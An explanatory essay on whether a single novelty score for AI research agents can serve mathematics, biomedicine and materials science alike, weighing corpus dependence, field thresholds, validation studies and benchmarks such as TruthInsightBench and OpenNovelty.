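| Field | Verifier | Reference corpus | Threshold for "new enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker for the formal statement; people confirm that it says what the theorem says | Papers, books and problem lists, including old work that no index covers | No earlier proof of the statement. Specialists then judge the method and its importance, and prize bodies and the community assign credit |
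| Biomedicine | Assays in cells and organoids, then animals and clinical trials | Papers, patents, trial records and sometimes a laboratory's own unpublished results | A new link between compound, disease and mechanism, as referees see it; for a patent, one that is also not obvious |
| Materials science | X-ray diffraction and other measurements of composition and structure | Databases of known and computed crystals, including disordered ones | A composition or structure that differs by more than a small variation, as referees and specialists judge it |

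## Whether one novelty score can serve every field

If one novelty score worked in mathematics, biomedicine and materials science, builders could move a research agent between fields without designing a new test each time. The argument that no such score can exist has five premises:

1. A novelty score means nothing apart from the reference corpus behind it.
2. Reference corpora differ between fields in coverage, access and format, so equal scores need not mean equal novelty.
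3. Each research community sets its own threshold for "new enough".
4. Researchers have validated novelty metrics mostly on labels from machine-learning conferences, so nobody knows whether the metrics work elsewhere.
5. The score matters less in a field that has a verifier, and nobody can check it in a field that has none.

Every premise has a serious objection, and some hold only in a weaker form. Together they still rule out a single novelty score with one cut-off for all of science, but not a shared procedure that each field runs on its own corpus.

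### Rules that hold for any corpus

Liu and Zhai's axioms seem to avoid the dependence on a corpus, because adding a copy of a paper to any corpus should lower that paper's score, whatever its field.

But each axiom compares two scores for the same paper, before and after a change to the corpus. Two thermometers with arbitrary scales can both rise when the room warms up, yet 70 on one may be 40 on the other. Similarly, the axioms can expose a bad metric in any field, but they cannot show that a score of 70 means the same degree of novelty for a theorem as for an enzyme.

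### One paper, two corpora

A more direct solution is to merge every field's literature into one corpus. An invented example shows what that would fix. Some ecologists want to know what delays the arrival of an invasive snail in ponds. They cannot simply average the arrival times, because several ponds are still free of snails when the study ends. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and they have a standard method for it called survival analysis. Suppose no ecologist has used this method before, and it reveals that shaded ponds stay free of snails longest.

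A check could split the paper into four claims, count them equally and look for each one in the corpus.

| Claim | Statistics corpus | Ecology corpus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method (survival analysis) | Known | New | Known |
| The question (what delays the snail) | New | Known | Known |
| Using this method on this question | New | New | New |
| The result (shaded ponds stay free longest) | New | New | New |
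| Share of claims that are new | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The paper gets the same score against either corpus alone, for opposite reasons. The merged corpus is best for checking whether anyone has published these claims before, but it does not settle whether the paper is new enough to publish. An ecology journal might welcome a method its readers have never seen, while a statistics journal might reject the paper because the method is old.

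Merging helps even less if the score is the distance to the nearest paper. If that distance is 0.60 in the statistics corpus and 0.25 in the ecology corpus, it is 0.25 in the merged corpus, because the nearest paper is still an ecology paper. The paper being scored is full of words about ponds and snails, so the statistics papers that describe its method have no effect on the score.

### Wider searches and rankings within a field

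Better search is reducing the differences in coverage. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that their agents read more of the literature, faster and across more fields, than they could themselves. Full-text search also finds things that no abstract mentions, such as the offhand remark in a 1981 paper that answered one of Erdős's problems. But agents cannot read papers behind a paywall, which Gusev and Bernal Neira call "public in name only". A wider search also does not help when a database describes a known crystal in a form the matching program cannot compare.

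Another remedy is to rank papers within each field instead of comparing raw scores, so that a paper might be in the top 5% of ecology papers. This removes differences in scale, but the ranking still depends on how well the metric measures novelty. *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven metrics after putting each one on a common scale within each of seven fields, from medicine to physics. It compared the scores with 2,226 survey responses in which researchers described what was new in one of their own papers. Some metrics matched the answers in many disciplines and others in only a few.

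The metrics also matched authors' judgments only weakly. For distance from earlier papers, one of the better metrics, papers that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33 times the odds of being called novel by their authors. That would raise a 50% chance to 57%. Authors may overrate their own work, and only 9.3% of those contacted replied, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### The metric described as domain-agnostic

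Wang and colleagues present relative neighbour density as a metric that works in any domain. The metric scores an idea by how isolated it is compared with its neighbours, so it already includes a kind of local ranking.

They tested it on two sets of papers, using a corpus of about 25 million biomedical abstracts and 2.6 million preprints. The novel computer science papers were 80 that NeurIPS 2024 had singled out and whose novelty its chairs had praised. The novel biomedical papers were 66 recent *Nature Medicine* articles. For papers no longer novel, they used 99 of the most cited older papers from each venue.

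The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Metric | Computer science | Biomedicine | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with ten related papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

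Relative neighbour density was the only one of the three to perform well in all the tests. The language model did much worse in biomedicine, so a judge validated only on machine-learning papers may not be reliable in other fields.

The figure of 0.362 is suspiciously low, however. Pooling the two sets would have given more than 0.6 even if every paper in one field had scored above every paper in the other, because comparisons within each field would not change. If the novel paper had lost every comparison between fields, the result would still have been 0.39. The mixed test must therefore have differed from a simple pool in its papers or its scoring, and the advantage of relative neighbour density on mixed papers is probably smaller than it looks.

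The labels are a bigger problem because all the novel papers date from 2024 or 2025 and all the others from 2023 or earlier. A rule based only on publication year would score a perfect 1 in both fields. Wang and colleagues chose old, famous papers as the non-novel examples because many similar papers have appeared since, and they concede that this may make the test too easy. In effect, the test measures how crowded a topic has become, which is related to novelty, but a research agent needs to sort ideas that are all from today.

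Wang and colleagues also argue that the scores are comparable across fields because they have the same distribution in every field. But matching distributions don't guarantee this. If every school gives its top mark to the best tenth of its pupils, the marks have the same distribution everywhere, yet the best pupils in one school may know far less than those in another. Similarly, a field whose researchers mostly repeat each other would still produce the same proportion of high scores as any other field.

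A paper that belongs to no single field causes a further difficulty. Liu and Zhai scored papers against a corpus from a distant domain and against one from another topic in the same domain. A paper should score higher against the distant corpus. It did so 90% of the time when the score was the plain distance to the nearest paper, and 59% of the time when it was relative neighbour density. In most of the cases where relative neighbour density failed, it had already reached its maximum of 100 against both corpora.

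### Labels from outside machine learning

Researchers have relied on machine-learning papers to test novelty metrics largely because conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews. Collecting expert ratings elsewhere is expensive. According to *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025), a cheaper approach is to check whether a new metric agrees with an older one, which works only if the older one measures novelty. A metric validated in one field may also not work in another, because citation habits differ between disciplines. Leibel and Bornmann make this point about a metric tested only on life scientists.

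The claim that novelty scores are untested across fields became much weaker in 2026. In the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, 30 teams tried to predict experts' novelty ratings. More than 41,000 experts had rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, according to Anajama's *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project...* (2026). LENS, a system from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, won. According to *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), LENS reads a paper and selected papers that it cites, and reconstructs what people knew at the time. It then weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty and gives a score from 0 to 100, with an interval and written reasons.

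LENS is the best evidence that one procedure can work across fields. It beat the other entries on every criterion, and one of the organizers says that software can now detect the experts' consensus more reliably than an individual expert can. But neither announcement gives LENS's accuracy or its results by field, so the win shows only that it came closer than the other entries. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* still lists applicability across disciplines among the risks to explore. LENS also depends on each paper's own references, so a paper that fails to cite its closest predecessor may look newer than it is.

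Other results outside machine learning are less encouraging. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. Widely used novelty metrics agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Language models acting as judges strongly favoured model-written hypotheses for novelty, so novelty judges are unreliable outside computer science too.

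The choice of labels can also change which metric looks best. In a second test, Shibayama and colleagues checked whether their seven metrics could tell Nobel laureates' papers from similar ones. The metric based on new combinations of phrases came second and the one based on distance from earlier papers came last, although distance was clearly the better of the two in the survey of authors.

### New enough for whom

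Different thresholds alone do not rule out a common scale. Journals could set different cutoffs on the same novelty score, just as universities set different pass marks on the same entrance exam. Bao and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained a model on their participants' preferences, and it outperformed leading judge models by up to 27% and agreed with experts better than the experts agreed with each other. It also revealed differences in taste between fields, so a single model can apply several communities' standards if it has learned them.

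Separate pass marks work only if communities want more or less of the same thing, and they often want different things. Shibayama and colleagues cite interviews in which reviewers of grant proposals in the humanities and social sciences recognized seven kinds of originality, including new data and work on a neglected area. The snail study could score well with such reviewers without a new method, but in a field that prizes new methods, no pass mark would make up for the lack of one.

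Standards also change within a field over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) objects that builders tune their systems to match human ratings as if those ratings were a fixed gold standard. A threshold set from last year's ratings may therefore need resetting.

### A rubric for ten fields

A rubric can avoid a single judgment of novelty by dividing the points among several qualities. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 40 tasks in ten fields, including astronomy, chemistry and neuroscience. Each task gives an agent the data from a published study and a neutral goal, but hides the study's conclusions. A language model then scores each of the agent's claims on 29 items in six groups.

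Four coding agents attempted the benchmark, all running on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their overall scores were between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank reliably. The shares below are averages over all the claims each agent made.

| Quality | Points available | Share earned by the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable evidence | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness | 15 | 9–14% |
| Control tests | 15 | 11–16% |
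| Holds on other datasets | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 29–33% |

Four of the novelty score's 10 points are for forming the claim from the data instead of copying it from elsewhere. An agent can earn those points by rediscovering something well known, which is new only in Boden's psychological sense, meaning new to the agent. The other 6 are for going beyond the literature published before a cut-off date. The study behind the task came out after that date, so an agent that reproduces the study's main finding can get full marks for novelty. The builders acknowledge that the model may have seen the study in training.

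A claim that everyone already knows could therefore lose 6 points and still score 94. These weights suit the builders' aim of rewarding well-supported claims, but a funder looking for new ideas would want different ones.

The total also depends heavily on the weights. With the published weights, the average claim from the agent Claude Code scores about 50 points. If auditable evidence and control tests swapped weights, the same claim would score about 31. The builders fixed the weights before testing, and removing the bonus points did not change the order of the four agents, but that check left the six weights unchanged. The same weights apply in every field, although a second dataset may be essential in neuroscience and irrelevant to a mathematical proof. Three to five tasks per field are too few to show whether the weights suit that field, and no human experts have yet calibrated the judge.

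The rubric still leaves the problem to the choice of weights, but it is an improvement because anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate the score. Fixed rules also build in judgments that may not suit every field, and they can be changed too. Arleo's *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?* describes a novelty detector that caps literature reviews and syntheses at 0.45 out of 1. In one test it applied the cap to a theoretical paper, while a follow-up study with data scored 0.72. A discipline that values synthesis would want to remove this rule. The detector also gave 0.70 to a deliberately fabricated paper with invented units, until Arleo added a separate check for evidence.

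### What a verifier changes

A proof checker makes a novelty score less important for filtering out bad ideas, because wrong proofs fail anyway. But novelty still has to be checked, because Lean will accept a proof of a known theorem. Nine of the 13 meaningful answers that Aletheia gave to Erdős's problems were already in the literature. Once a program can check correctness, novelty may be the main thing left to check. Kong and colleagues find that AI is strongest on tasks with an external check and much weaker on tasks that require novelty.

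Even without a verifier, a reader can check a low novelty score that names an earlier paper, but a high score is harder to check. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, measures how well the literature found by a search supports what reviewers write about novelty. For both human and AI reviewers, claims that a paper was novel received stronger support than claims that it was not. A search that finds nothing similar counts as support for novelty, while showing that a paper is not novel requires finding the specific earlier work. A poor search therefore makes work look newer than it is, which is most dangerous in fields with incomplete records.

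### What could replace a single score

**A cited list of the nearest earlier work** is the cheapest replacement. In the tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, finding five related abstracts and getting a verdict from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 8 cents per idea. Reading the list takes more resources, because a person has to do it. Liu and Zhai's 197 real disputes give some evidence that a list would help. In more than half of them, the earlier paper that the reviewer named was among the 20 nearest, although all the disputes came from a machine-learning conference. A list also needs no common scale, because an ecologist and a statistician can each apply their own standards to it. But it could miss relevant work, since the 20 papers nearest to the snail study might all be about ponds.

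**A verdict for each claim** deals with that problem by searching for the method and the question separately. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a system that extracts a paper's main task and up to two claimed contributions, searches for each, and checks every quotation against the stored source. It still produces a score, but reviewers can inspect and dispute the evidence behind it. *OpenNovelty* (2026) compares full texts and links every judgment to a citation. For the snail study, such a system could help editors in both fields by naming the earlier papers that contain the method and the question, and reporting that it found no earlier source for the other two claims.

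Claim-by-claim checking uses more tokens, about half a million per paper for OpenNovelty. In Liu and Zhai's tests, OpenNovelty marked 98% to 99% of contributions as already known when the corpus contained an exact copy of the paper, and 12% with the unaltered corpus. Some of that 12% may be correct, since real papers sometimes repeat earlier work.

Later outcomes show what happened to an idea, but they take years. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) avoids the wait by giving a system only the literature from before a cutoff date and matching its ideas to papers from the next 30 months. An idea scores well if a matching paper appeared at a good venue and attracted citations. Across ten AI topics, these scores correlated at −0.29 with a language model's novelty ratings.

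Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, but the method itself could also produce a negative correlation, because an idea that nobody else had within 30 months gets no credit, and such ideas may include the most novel ones. *Bias against Novelty in Science* reports that papers with unusual combinations of references take longer to gain recognition, and that other fields cite them more heavily but their own field does not. Two years of citations from ecologists might therefore not reflect the value of the snail study at all.

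*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) uses citations to train a model to propose ideas, calling them an imperfect signal but one that researchers can collect at scale. Data from after publication may add little to measures of novelty. Shibayama and colleagues found that metrics using such data had no clear advantage over those available on the day a paper appears.

Replication is a stronger test of whether a finding is true, but it requires a new study each time. Programs that predict whether a finding will replicate are not yet a substitute. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, claims that later failed to replicate received confidence scores that were too high, and most of their scores overlapped with those of claims that succeeded. A successful replication also does not show whether a finding is novel, since the findings that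 replicate most reliably include well-known ones.
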